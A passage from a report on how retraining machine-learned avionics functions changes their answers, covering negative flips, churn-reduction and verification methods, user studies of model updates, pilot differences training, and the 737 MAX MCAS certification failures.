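| Only the training run | 30.2 | 30.3 | 6.4 |
| Twice as many images per category | 28.6 | 23.7 | 4.0 |
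| A larger network | 30.2 | 25.9 | 4.9 |
| 500 additional categories | 19.3 | 23.7 | 8.1 |

Doubling the data clearly helped, but about one in six of the new version's errors was on an image that the old version had classified correctly. Adding categories damaged existing behaviour most, which matters for a manufacturer that wants a traffic function to recognise drones as well as aeroplanes. Starting both versions from the same pretrained weights did not solve the problem. When Yan and colleagues did this on a collection of wildlife photographs, the negative flip rate was 7.8%.

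Recent language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. They set each model to always output its most probable next word, so every flip came from the change of version.

When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 points, but the new model wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu divide by the old model's correct answers, which gives a negative flip rate of 29.3% and backward compatibility of 70.7%. Yan and colleagues divide by all the questions, which would give a negative flip rate of 12.2%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

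Both models found these questions hard and had to answer without working through them first, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On school-level arithmetic problems, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers, or 2.6%. That is more encouraging for a well-tested cockpit function with few errors, but by a rough calculation, nearly 40% of the few errors remaining on those problems were new. The invented traffic advisory example, in which half the remaining errors were new, is therefore severe but not absurd.

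#### Predicting which answers will change

If flips happened only among borderline answers, engineers could warn pilots about those answers in advance. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence identified the flips. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen flip had lower confidence than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the Qwen update, the score was 0.81 on the multiple-choice questions but only 0.45 on one set of programming tasks. None of the other signals they tried worked best for every task and update.

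A more direct method is to retrain the model before an update is needed and compare its predictions with the original's. In tests on chemistry data, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that disagreement with one extra model, trained on a resampled version of the data, identified predictions likely to change after retraining better than the original model's own uncertainty did. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, found that such disagreement can also expose answers that are already wrong. An avionics manufacturer could use this method to list the encounters that a future version might handle differently, and instructors could avoid teaching pilots to rely on the current answers in those encounters.

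### Training a new version to agree with the old one

Engineers can add a penalty for disagreement to the cost that training tries to reduce:

total cost = cost of errors + λ × distance from the old version's outputs

With λ at zero this is ordinary training, and with a very large λ the new version becomes a copy of the old one.

Cormier and colleagues applied the idea by changing the training targets. If the correct output is 1 and the old model gave 0.6, weighting the two equally gives the new model a target of 0.8. Where the old model was wrong, the target stays on the correct side of the decision threshold. They tested this on three small data sets with three types of model, and churn fell in all nine combinations, generally by about 20% and at most by 46%. Accuracy hardly changed, although they warn that a stronger pull towards the old model makes the new one less sensitive to good changes.

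Distillation trains a new model to match both the correct answers and an old model's outputs. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proved that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. The new model also learns to copy the old one's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues introduced focal distillation, which gives six times as much weight to agreement on images that the old model classified correctly. They compared the methods by training the same type of network twice on ImageNet.

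| Method | New error (%) | Negative flips (%) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3 | 6.4 | 12 |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1 | 3.9 | 12 |
| Focal distillation | 30.5 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 16 networks averaged | 26.0 | 1.7 | 187 |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips with a very small loss of accuracy. The trade-off was less favourable when the new network was larger than the old one. In that case, matching the old network's raw scores would prevent about 197 negative flips per 10,000 images but add 68 errors overall. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unexpected error does compared with an expected one.

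The last row shows results for an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores the computer averages. Averaging cancels some of the accidental differences between training runs, so two independently trained ensembles agree more often than two single networks. But both versions have to be ensembles, and each needs about sixteen times the memory and computation of a single network, which would be a serious burden on an aircraft computer.

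Keeping only the old and new versions takes fewer resources. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, combine the two models' predictions and report less churn than with competing methods. Sheng and Lu instead sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. In one case this caught 29.4% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another it caught 26.7% but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because using the old model's answers also discarded correct ones that only the new model had given. In an aircraft, the rule for combining or choosing between the versions would be part of the function, so the manufacturer would have to test it too.

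These methods protect only the behaviour that engineers specify. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs on which the old model withstood small disturbances and the new one does not, even if both classify the undisturbed input correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting performance on old categories may leave the model poorly fitted to newly added ones. For example, a traffic function trained this way might still recognise airliners well but be slow to recognise drones.

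### Testing an update against recorded cases

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that every new version must handle correctly. Software engineers have long used regression suites, and the suites don't require a special training method. For a learned function, the suite can include encounters from past incidents and situations that pilots often meet.

A small suite may miss many negative flips. If engineers drew 100 encounters at random from the 9,500 that the old traffic advisory got right, the suite would contain about two of the 200 negative flips on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. If the flips all involved drones and the suite had no drones, it would find none of them. Cormier and colleagues also warn against testing many candidates on the same fixed set, because some will seem better by luck.

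They recommend running both versions on many fresh, unlabelled cases and examining only those where the answers differ. This suits aviation because recorded flights are plentiful and expert judgement is expensive. Every negative flip is a disagreement between the versions, so in the traffic advisory example experts would find all 200 by checking 500 to 700 encounters instead of 10,000.

They would still need to look at the individual cases. A standard test of whether the new version is better only compares the number of improvements with the number of losses. According to Cormier and colleagues, 59 improvements among 100 differences are enough for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The advisory's 300 repairs and 200 new errors would pass easily, but the result would not show where the new errors were.

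Comparing single answers can also miss changes that develop over an encounter. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) found that a network closely matched the advice table it was meant to replace, yet reversed its advice more often than expected in simulated encounters. A pilot would notice those reversals more than slightly lower agreement with the table, so engineers should replay whole encounters as well as compare single answers.

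### Bounding the difference over a whole region

Differential verification is an attempt to prove a limit on how much two networks' outputs can differ for any input in a region, including inputs that nobody has recorded. Calculating each network's range of outputs separately and then comparing the ranges ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input.

For example, a network with a single weight might multiply its input by 2.0 in the old version and by 2.1 in the new one. For inputs from 0 to 10, the old output lies between 0 and 20 and the new one between 0 and 21. These ranges alone show only that the old output minus the new one lies between −21 and 20. The actual difference is −0.1 times the input, so it lies between −1 and 0. *ReluDiff* (2020) points out that ranges computed separately for each network cannot even prove that two identical networks always agree.

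ReluDiff therefore follows the difference through both networks, layer by layer. Suppose a layer of the old network has weights W and b and receives h, while the same layer of the new one has W′ and b′ and receives h′. Before the layer switches any neurons off, the difference between its outputs is

W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′ + (b − b′)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the others add this layer's contribution. At the input, h and h′ are equal, so the difference starts at zero. The program must approximate neurons that could be either on or off within the region, which loosens the bounds. *NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the bounds, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) tightened them in another way with a tool called VeryDiff. If VeryDiff cannot prove the property for a region, it splits the region in half and tries again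 on each half.

Teuber and colleagues consider several definitions of equivalence. The simplest requires each score to differ by at most ε between the two versions, so the advice stays the same wherever the old version's best score exceeded its second-best by more than 2ε.

A stricter requirement is that both versions always choose the same answer. Tracking the difference between the versions does not make this easier to prove, and the requirement usually fails over a large region of inputs. Teuber and colleagues had in mind networks pruned before use (with some weights removed to save space), but retraining also moves the borders between answers.

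They therefore propose requiring agreement only where the old version was confident. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the scores. In the encounter with scores of 0.3, 2.1 and 1.4, confidence in "turn left" would be about 0.60. A manufacturer that set the threshold at 0.9 could promise that clear-cut advice would survive the update, but the promise would not cover this encounter. The pilot would need to know which advice was clear-cut, and the display shows only "turn left".

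On networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier. The computation can still grow exponentially in the worst case, as it can for proofs about a single network. The method works best when the two networks have the same structure and similar weights. A version fine-tuned from the old one may be similar enough, but one trained from a new random start probably won't be, because W − W′ will be large in every layer.

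The most recent figures on network size come from a related problem, checking whether one network gives the same answer to slightly different inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) extended VeryDiff to this problem in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. They handled networks up to 500 neurons wide and others with six layers of 50 neurons, with up to 561 inputs. Earlier tools for the problem had managed about 15 neurons. If comparing two versions scales similarly, engineers could now apply it to networks with a few hundred neurons, which would include the small networks in research on ACAS Xu. A camera system with a hundred million weights would still be far too large.

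### When stability preserves old faults

The easiest way to make a new version perfectly stable is to install the old one again. Churn and negative flips would both be zero, and all 500 errors would remain. A limit on churn also limits improvement, because every repair changes an answer:

error rate of new version ≥ error rate of old version − churn

If an authority allowed the traffic advisory only 1% churn, the new version would make at least 400 errors in 10,000 encounters, however good the new data were. One update could not fully repair a fault that affected 3% of encounters.

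Keeping an old version means keeping errors that the new one would fix, even when the new one introduces errors of its own. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements wrong.

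A limit on negative flips is better because it leaves engineers free to repair errors. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes training methods that hold the negative flip rate at zero or below a fixed limit. However, this rate omits some changes that matter to pilots and that only churn measures. In some encounters, for example, a left turn and a right turn may both be safe. A new version that switches from one to the other makes no error, but it breaks a pattern that pilots may have relied on.

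Both measures also count every encounter equally. If the 300 repaired errors were needless turns for distant traffic and the 200 new ones were failures to warn about drones close ahead, the update would be more accurate but also more dangerous. If the two groups were reversed, most pilots would gladly relearn how the function behaves.

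## Experiments on people: how an update affects what users expect

To study whether users notice an update and what they do about it, researchers let people learn how a system behaves and then change the system. Comparing the two versions of a model only shows which answers changed. Most of these experiments use paid online participants and simple tasks, and a few involve drivers. The research on pilots is about switching between aircraft types, and there seems to be no published experiment in which pilots learned a function and then flew with a retrained version.

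### Learning where a system fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a computer game in which players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer, which the player can accept, or the player can press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The rule for what counts as defective is random, so players can't learn to judge the objects themselves and have to learn when Marvin is wrong.

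If Marvin is right with probability p, accepting all its advice makes money only when

0.04p − 0.16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8

The researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the game and paid them about $20 an hour on average. They discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, so the results may exaggerate how well people learn.

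On average, players came closer to the best possible score as the game went on, although nobody explained how Marvin worked. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on those. She then lost three times on small blue circles, learned to override those too, and lost again on a red one. She began to treat all small circles alike only after that loss. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

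Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Players scored higher when one combination of features, such as "red and square", covered all the errors than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The researchers then made the pattern less reliable. In two versions, Marvin was wrong in 85% or 70% of the cases that fitted the pattern and never wrong outside it. The share of players making the best choice still rose with practice, though players had more trouble with the 70% version. When Marvin was wrong in 85% of the cases inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to half even with practice.

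The payoffs may partly explain that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting advice that was right 85% of the time earned an average of only 1 cent a round, compared with 4 cents when the advice there was always right, so a player who gave up and always pressed "compute" lost very little.

Bansal and colleagues point out that a deterministic system can produce the same difficulty if it uses features the person cannot see. The hypothetical runway-sign classifier uses such features, so a pilot may be unable to learn its pattern of errors even though frozen weights keep the pattern constant.

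The game also tests something slightly different from anticipation, because players saw Marvin's advice before they decided and had to predict only whether it was right, not what it would be. Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, still found that few studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that break learned expectations

In a companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues examined what happens when Marvin changes after players have got to know it. They found that a more accurate version can lower the joint performance of person and machine if it makes errors where the old version was right.

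Suppose, in an invented example with the same payoffs, that the old Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in every 100, all of them small circles. The new version is wrong about only 15, all of them blue squares. A player who has fully learned the old pattern keeps overriding small circles and accepting everything else.

| Player and version | Advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
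|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced player, old version | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Same player just after the update | 80 | 15 | $0.20 |
| Newcomer who accepts everything, new version | 100 | 15 | $1.00 |
| Experienced player after relearning | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

The update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, but the experienced player's earnings almost disappear. Until that player relearns the pattern, knowing the old version leaves them earning less than a newcomer. The heavy penalty makes the loss larger but does not cause it. Even if wrong advice cost only 4 cents, the experienced player would earn $2.00 just after the update, while the newcomer would earn $2.80.

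If the new version's 15 errors had all been small circles, the experienced player would still have earned $3.20. The player would have missed out on only 20 cents, by overriding Marvin on the five small circles it now got right. This is the practical reason for engineers to limit negative flips when they retrain a model.

### When only the explanation changes

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed the reasons a model displayed but kept its predictions the same, to see how such an update affects people's feelings about the model.

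In their first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. For each of 30 mushrooms, participants looked at five features and made a guess. They then saw the model's prediction, explained by the two features that had contributed most to it, and gave a final answer. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update, handed out a questionnaire and added a ten-second wait to make the update seem real. From then on, the explanations stayed the same for one group, usually kept one of the two features for another, and usually kept neither for a third.

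Participants received $1.80, plus 4 cents for each correct final answer if they got at least 55% right. Nobody told them during the experiment which answers were correct. They noticed to some extent that the explanations had changed, but the changes had no reliable effect on how often they adopted the model's answer or on their stated trust and satisfaction.

Two further experiments, with 394 and 412 people, used loan applications, where most people have some idea of what matters. In one, the explanations switched from features that seemed irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as the applicant's income. Among participants who saw the largest change, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the group with unchanged explanations. In the other, the explanations switched from sensible features to irrelevant ones, and satisfaction fell by 0.39. Stated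 trust also rose in the first experiment, by 0.27, and fell in the second, by 0.20, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Again, participants adopted the model's answers about as often as before.

If the same holds in a cockpit, changing the text beneath a traffic advisory could affect how much pilots like the system but not how often they follow it. A survey of pilots' trust after an update would then be a poor substitute for observing what they do.

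The more the explanations seemed to have changed, the more participants believed the model had become more accurate. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect any update to be an improvement, as with new generations of consumer products. An airline notice that mentions only an "improved" function could encourage the same belief among pilots.

The questionnaire also directly tested whether participants could anticipate the model's predictions, which is rare. The researchers had chosen the first 15 mushrooms to repeat three patterns, such as "smooth cap and closely spaced gills: poisonous". They then asked what the model would predict for each pattern. Only 98 of the 361 participants (27%) answered all three questions correctly, and the figures for the loan experiments were 28% and 29%. Guessing between two answers would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Participants had seen few examples,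 but they had seen the main reasons for every prediction.

Most participants therefore had no accurate expectations that the update could violate. Among those who had answered all three loan questions correctly, the effects on satisfaction were larger, at 0.69 and −0.61. Experienced pilots are probably more like this group than like the average participant.

### Noticing an unannounced change

*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice an unannounced model update. In the experiment, 252 online participants tried to identify people in portraits from the American Civil War, using a face-recognition model that searched a database and listed possible matches. Each participant did eight searches, and each search used either a 2017 model or a 2021 model, chosen at random. From the second search onwards, participants had to say whether the model was the same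 as in the previous search.

They were right 48.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the old model returned an average of 378 candidates and the new one 20, and the screen showed these counts side by side.

Participants reported a change in 57% of their answers when the model had changed and in 62% when it had stayed the same. They seem to have been inclined to report a change in either case, perhaps because nearly every search used a new portrait and the results looked different anyway. Mohanty and colleagues instead conclude that participants were better at identifying changes than at recognising when the model had stayed the same.

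The new model still changed participants' behavior. They spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer results and had 46% higher odds of judging any two photographs to be a match. They also rated the new model as more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100). When correct matches were among the results, participants found 63% of them with the new model and 56% with the old one. That gain was small compared with the improvement in the model's own success at retrieving correct matches, which rose from 54% to 76%. The rate of false identifications hardly changed.

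A pilot could likewise start acting differently after an update without being able to say that anything had changed. The experiment's detection rate is a poor guide to how often pilots would notice an update, because the two models alternated at random and participants never had time to get used to either. A pilot who had flown with one version for years would be more likely to notice a new one.

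In a second study, the researchers told ten regular users of a photo-identification website that a new model was available, but not how it differed. For two weeks, the users kept a diary and could switch between the old and new models. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and chose both for 19.

Users' theories about the models conflicted. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used more of the face. Two believed that headgear affected the old model's results. One found the old model slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results. The announcement encouraged users to look for differences but did not help them work out what they were. Users could also compare both models on the same photograph, whereas a pilot could not compare versions once the airline had replaced the old one.

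### Drivers and software updates

Car manufacturers already send such changes to customers wirelessly. Mohanty and colleagues cite the case of a Tesla driver whose car suddenly swerved towards the median at high speed after an update in September 2023. The driver had to intervene, and several others reported similar problems.

In a University of Iowa dissertation, *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) studied how well drivers understood new versions of driver-assistance systems. Features that worked as they had in the previous version helped drivers understand the new one, while inconsistent features made it harder. This matches the result of Bansal's game, but with equipment that people use when driving.

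Drivers who had tried a new collision warning or intervention system were more confident that they understood it, but did not understand it better. Drivers who had tried one that helped control the car did understand it better, though they were not necessarily more confident.

One likely reason is that steering assistance gives continuous feedback, as the F-15 did for its test pilots, while a few collision warnings may make a system seem familiar without helping drivers predict the next one. If the same is true of a traffic advisory, a short demonstration after an update could make pilots more confident without improving their predictions.

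Instruction may help more than a demonstration. St. Louis American's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology* describes two driving-simulator studies at the University of Iowa in a project backed by Toyota. One assessed how well drivers understood wireless updates without being taught about them, and the other measured the benefit of teaching them. The project also produced a tool that designers can use to measure how much an update changes a system. A Toyota scientist said that education may help build "trust, acceptance and use", but drivers could trust, accept and use an updated system without knowing what the car will do next.

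### Negative transfer between aircraft

Psychologists call it negative transfer when a person carries a practised response into a situation that needs a different one. Suppose pilots at the airport with parallel runways are used to ignoring needless "turn left" advice. If the improved version gives that advice only when the other aircraft has strayed from its path, pilots who still ignore it will miss a real warning.

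Practice on one system usually helps with a similar one, as Kim found for features that stayed consistent. It is most likely to hurt when the new situation looks like the old one but requires a different response. A retrained model may be worse than a new aircraft in this respect, because a pilot who changes aircraft sees a different instrument panel, whereas an update can change the advice without changing the display.

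The magazine Flying describes pilots' earliest habits as deeply ingrained and likely to resurface under pressure. Its examples include go-arounds (abandoned landings), landing flares and the use of controls in emergencies. A pilot could therefore pass a quiz on the ground about an update and still give the old response in the air.

Airlines spend less on training and can schedule pilots more flexibly when similar aircraft share a type rating, the qualification to fly a particular type, according to *The Common/Same Type Rating* (1989). But differences between flight decks beyond certain limits can increase workload and reduce crew performance. The paper also warns that keeping aircraft alike can delay new technology, including technology that improves safety. Manufacturers face a similar dilemma when they limit how far a retrained model may depart from the old one.

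Researchers have studied several such pairs of aircraft. *The effects of mixed-fleet flying of the Boeing 737-200 and -300* (Lyall, 1990) examined two generations of the same airliner. *Risks Associated With Pilots Flying Dissimilar Aircraft* (PRISM, 2014) describes a deliberately severe case that Lyall later worked on with Christopher Wickens, in which a pilot flies only one type for six months and then has to fly another without refresher training on it.

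Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, took a more systematic approach to the Boeing 767-400 and 777. They first identified how flying both aircraft might lead pilots into error, then separated the potentially critical problems, which needed further testing, from minor ones that training and procedures could address. A study over time, which included video recordings of pilots, followed up the critical problems. A manufacturer could sort a retrained model's changed answers the same way and reserve simulator tests for those where an old habit would do serious harm.

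An ATR 72 accident that killed 49 people may show how serious the harm can be. Travel Radar reports that one probable cause was an incorrect procedure during a missed approach, which led the pilot to pitch up too far. The investigators recommended better training for pilots moving from the basic ATR 72 to the ATR 72-600, which has electronic displays instead of traditional instruments. This suggests that they considered the change of cockpit relevant, but it does not prove that a habit from the older aircraft caused the error. Many pilots have made the same move safely.

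### What an update resets

When people say that an update "resets" a user's expectations, they could mean that it erases them, leaves them in place but makes some of them wrong, or damages only the user's trust. The evidence fits the second meaning best. Nothing in these experiments suggests that people forget an old version when a new one arrives. In the invented version of Bansal's game, the experienced player would have been better off forgetting, since the newcomer earned five times as much just after the update. The update does reset the value of the player's experience as evidence, and the player may not know it.

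Users' trust in a model can change separately from how they use it. Wang and Yin's participants changed their opinion of a model whose answers had not changed, but went on using it as before. In the face-recognition experiment, people changed how they worked even though they could not tell that the model was different.

None of these experiments randomly assigned users to be told or not told about the same change, so they do not show how much faster people relearn after an announcement. Wang and Yin told all their participants about the change. Mohanty and colleagues told nobody in one study and everyone in the other, but the two studies had different participants and tasks.

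A simple calculation suggests that the difference could be large. One standard way to estimate reliability from experience is

(times right + 1) / (times seen + 2)

A player who has seen Marvin judge 40 blue squares correctly would estimate its reliability at 41/42, or 98%. Suppose an unannounced update makes Marvin wrong about every blue square. The player's estimate would fall below the break-even point of 80% only after ten losses, when it reaches 41/52, or 79%. A player who knew that past experience with blue squares no longer applied would return to an estimate of 1/2 and override Marvin immediately.

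Real players may react much faster, like the one who started overriding small red circles after a single loss. But the formula shows that long experience can delay relearning, because the more often a function has been right, the more reasonable it is to dismiss its first new error as an accident.

The content of the announcement matters too. A player who hears only that Marvin has changed, and discards all previous experience, will override good advice about every kind of object until they relearn when to trust it. If the notice identifies blue squares as the objects affected, the player can keep following good advice about the others. To write such a notice for a retrained model, engineers must know where its answers changed and describe those situations in terms of what the pilot can see.

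Without that information, a pilot might take years to learn about the changes. In the earlier example, the retrained traffic advisory introduced new errors in 2% of encounters. A pilot who has 50 encounters a year would see an average of one such error a year, with a 36% chance of seeing none in the first year. The player in Bansal's game made five costly mistakes before she understood a very simple pattern. At one error a year, the pilot would need five years to see that many, and another update might arrive before then.

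### From online games to the flight deck

Pilots have some advantages over the volunteers in these experiments. They know their subject, are trained on their equipment and care more about the result than volunteers who stand to earn 4 cents. Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which people with enough expertise adjusted their trust as they watched a system's performance change. Novices may instead expect a system to correct its own errors. An airline can also require pilots to read about an update and practise with it, while online participants usually get a few minutes of instruction.

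But learning is easier in the games than in flight. Marvin made frequent errors, and the player found out after every choice whether it had been right. A pilot who follows a needless "turn left" may never find out that it was needless, because the turn keeps the aircraft apart and the flight continues normally. Pilots also have other work to do at the same time, and they have formed their habits over years, while online participants had only a few minutes.

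Like the people in these experiments, pilots probably learn simple, consistent error patterns more easily than complicated or irregular ones, because this depends on general limits of memory and attention. A change in familiar behaviour can probably also cause pilots to make errors even when the new version is more accurate, a finding that the research on drivers supports. The exact figures, such as learning a pattern in 45 rounds or judging correctly 49% of the time whether a model has changed, are much less reliable guides to how quickly a pilot would adapt, because they depend heavily on the design of the task.

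A flight simulator could remove the main difficulty, which is that the important encounters are rare. In one afternoon, instructors could present the encounters changed by the update that a pilot would otherwise meet over several years, and show the correct outcome after each. The simulator would have to run the new weights, and someone would first have to identify which encounters to include.

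## Service records: software changes that pilots had to relearn

Pilots practise encounters that a software change has altered only after someone decides they need the training. That decision depends on a series of engineering and training reviews, which get most of their information from the manufacturer. The cases below involve conventional software, except for ACAS X, whose logic a computer optimised before approval. None involves a neural network that a manufacturer retrained while it was in service.

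### How a change reaches a pilot

US and European rules classify changes to a type design as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The manufacturer normally proposes the classification, and in Europe a company with the right approval can classify a change as minor and approve it without asking EASA.

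Retraining a model could be a major change, because a change in behaviour can affect operational characteristics. But someone has to judge whether the effect is "appreciable". In the earlier example, the retrained traffic advisory cut errors from 5% to 4%, but it got 2% of encounters wrong that the old version had got right. An engineer who looked only at the overall error rate might call this a minor improvement.

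For software, DO-178C also calls for a change impact analysis. Engineers look for every requirement, piece of code and test that the change could affect, check timing and memory, and verify the affected parts again. If they change the threshold in a rule-based traffic advisory from three miles to four, they can find the few requirements and tests that depend on it. They can't trace requirements to weights this way in a retrained network, so they may conclude that the whole function needs retesting. If the weights are in a separate file, as in the helicopter weight estimator, the engineers may instead conclude that only data has changed.

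Even a thorough analysis only establishes whether the software still meets its requirements. If the requirements allow errors in 5% of encounters, a new version can meet them while making errors in different encounters than the old one did.

Other specialists decide what pilots need to learn. In the US, an FAA Flight Standardization Board compares the changed aircraft with the one pilots already fly. In Europe, EASA reviews training data that the manufacturer proposes. The reviewers assign a training level to each difference in equipment, displays, procedures or handling. The levels run from A, the least demanding, to E, which is the reverse of the order used for software assurance levels.

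| Level | Training on the difference |
|---|---|
| A | Self-instruction, such as reading a bulletin |
| B | Aided instruction, such as a computer-based lesson |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system |
| D | Practice on a device that can fly the relevant manoeuvres |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator or the aircraft |

Pilots receive only information at levels A and B. They start to practise at level C.

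Many software updates need only the lower levels of pilot training. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a package of updates for the A320, A330 and A380, all of which need only level A or B training. One update keeps the autopilot, flight director and autothrust available in a simpler mode when the flight management system fails, whereas previously they disconnected. A pilot who remembers the old behaviour will get ready to fly by hand and find the autopilot still working. Reading about this change is probably enough, because one sentence describes it and the surprise is harmless.

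A change is easiest to introduce with little or no training when the displays and procedures stay the same. The retrained traffic advisory would still show "turn left" in the same place, and pilots would still have to follow it. The change might be listed only as "improved traffic advisory, no change to procedures", which would justify level A training or none. Pilots could then be left unaware of the new errors even though everyone had followed the rules.

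Reviewers can also set the wrong level because they have an outdated description of the function. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a new function in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. It worked in manual flight with the flaps up. When a sensor measured a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian accident investigators' finding that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement. The original limit was about 0.6 degrees.

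Insurance Journal (2020), covering an investigation by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, reports that Boeing did not point out the MCAS revisions to the FAA's certification engineers. Soon afterwards, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilot manuals and training materials. The official who approved the removal told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but those responsible for approving the level of pilot training did not, according to a passage from the investigation in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The FAA set level B training for pilots moving from the previous 737, which let them convert without time in a simulator.

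Boeing had reasons to make MCAS sound familiar. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the US House investigation, describe a company document that mentions the effect on certification and training and sets out a plan to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not list MCAS as one, so the agency did not concentrate on it.

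Without a description of MCAS, pilots had to rely on what they knew about earlier 737s. On those aircraft, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down. MCAS disabled this function while it was operating. MCAS also stopped after each movement and could start again a few seconds later, whereas pilots expected a runaway stabiliser to move continuously.

In October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with an angle-of-attack sensor that was 21 degrees out of alignment, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the next two flights. On the first, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to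 the stabiliser. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention using the switches that cut the power. The next day's crew did not have that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

In March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the official finding that recovery was impossible without a suitable procedure or training. But Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin after the first accident, so this crew should have had more information than Lion Air's.

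Boeing's classification of an unintended MCAS activation as less than hazardous also affected testing. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, investigators said that Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a simulator or examine repeated activations. Boeing also followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

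Authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. Boeing redesigned MCAS, and the FAA required simulator training before US airlines could fly the aircraft again. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General still lists two recommendations from its investigation as open. One is to update the rule on changed products, and the other is to improve how FAA specialists evaluate aircraft and set training requirements.

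Boeing made MCAS stronger before airlines received the aircraft, so no airline pilot had learned the weaker version, and the accidents do not show how hard it is to relearn a function after an update. Its designers could also have explained MCAS in a few sentences, which may be impossible for a neural network. But the same administrative failure could happen with a learned function. If reviewers set the training level after trying one set of weights, and engineers then retrain the model before approval, the training level will be based on weights that the approved aircraft does not use.

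### The spoken instruction in TCAS II

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, tracks nearby aircraft and issues resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend or change vertical speed. Version 7.0 included "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", an instruction to reduce the rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. The display showed the required rate, but the spoken advisory did not specify whether to go up or down.

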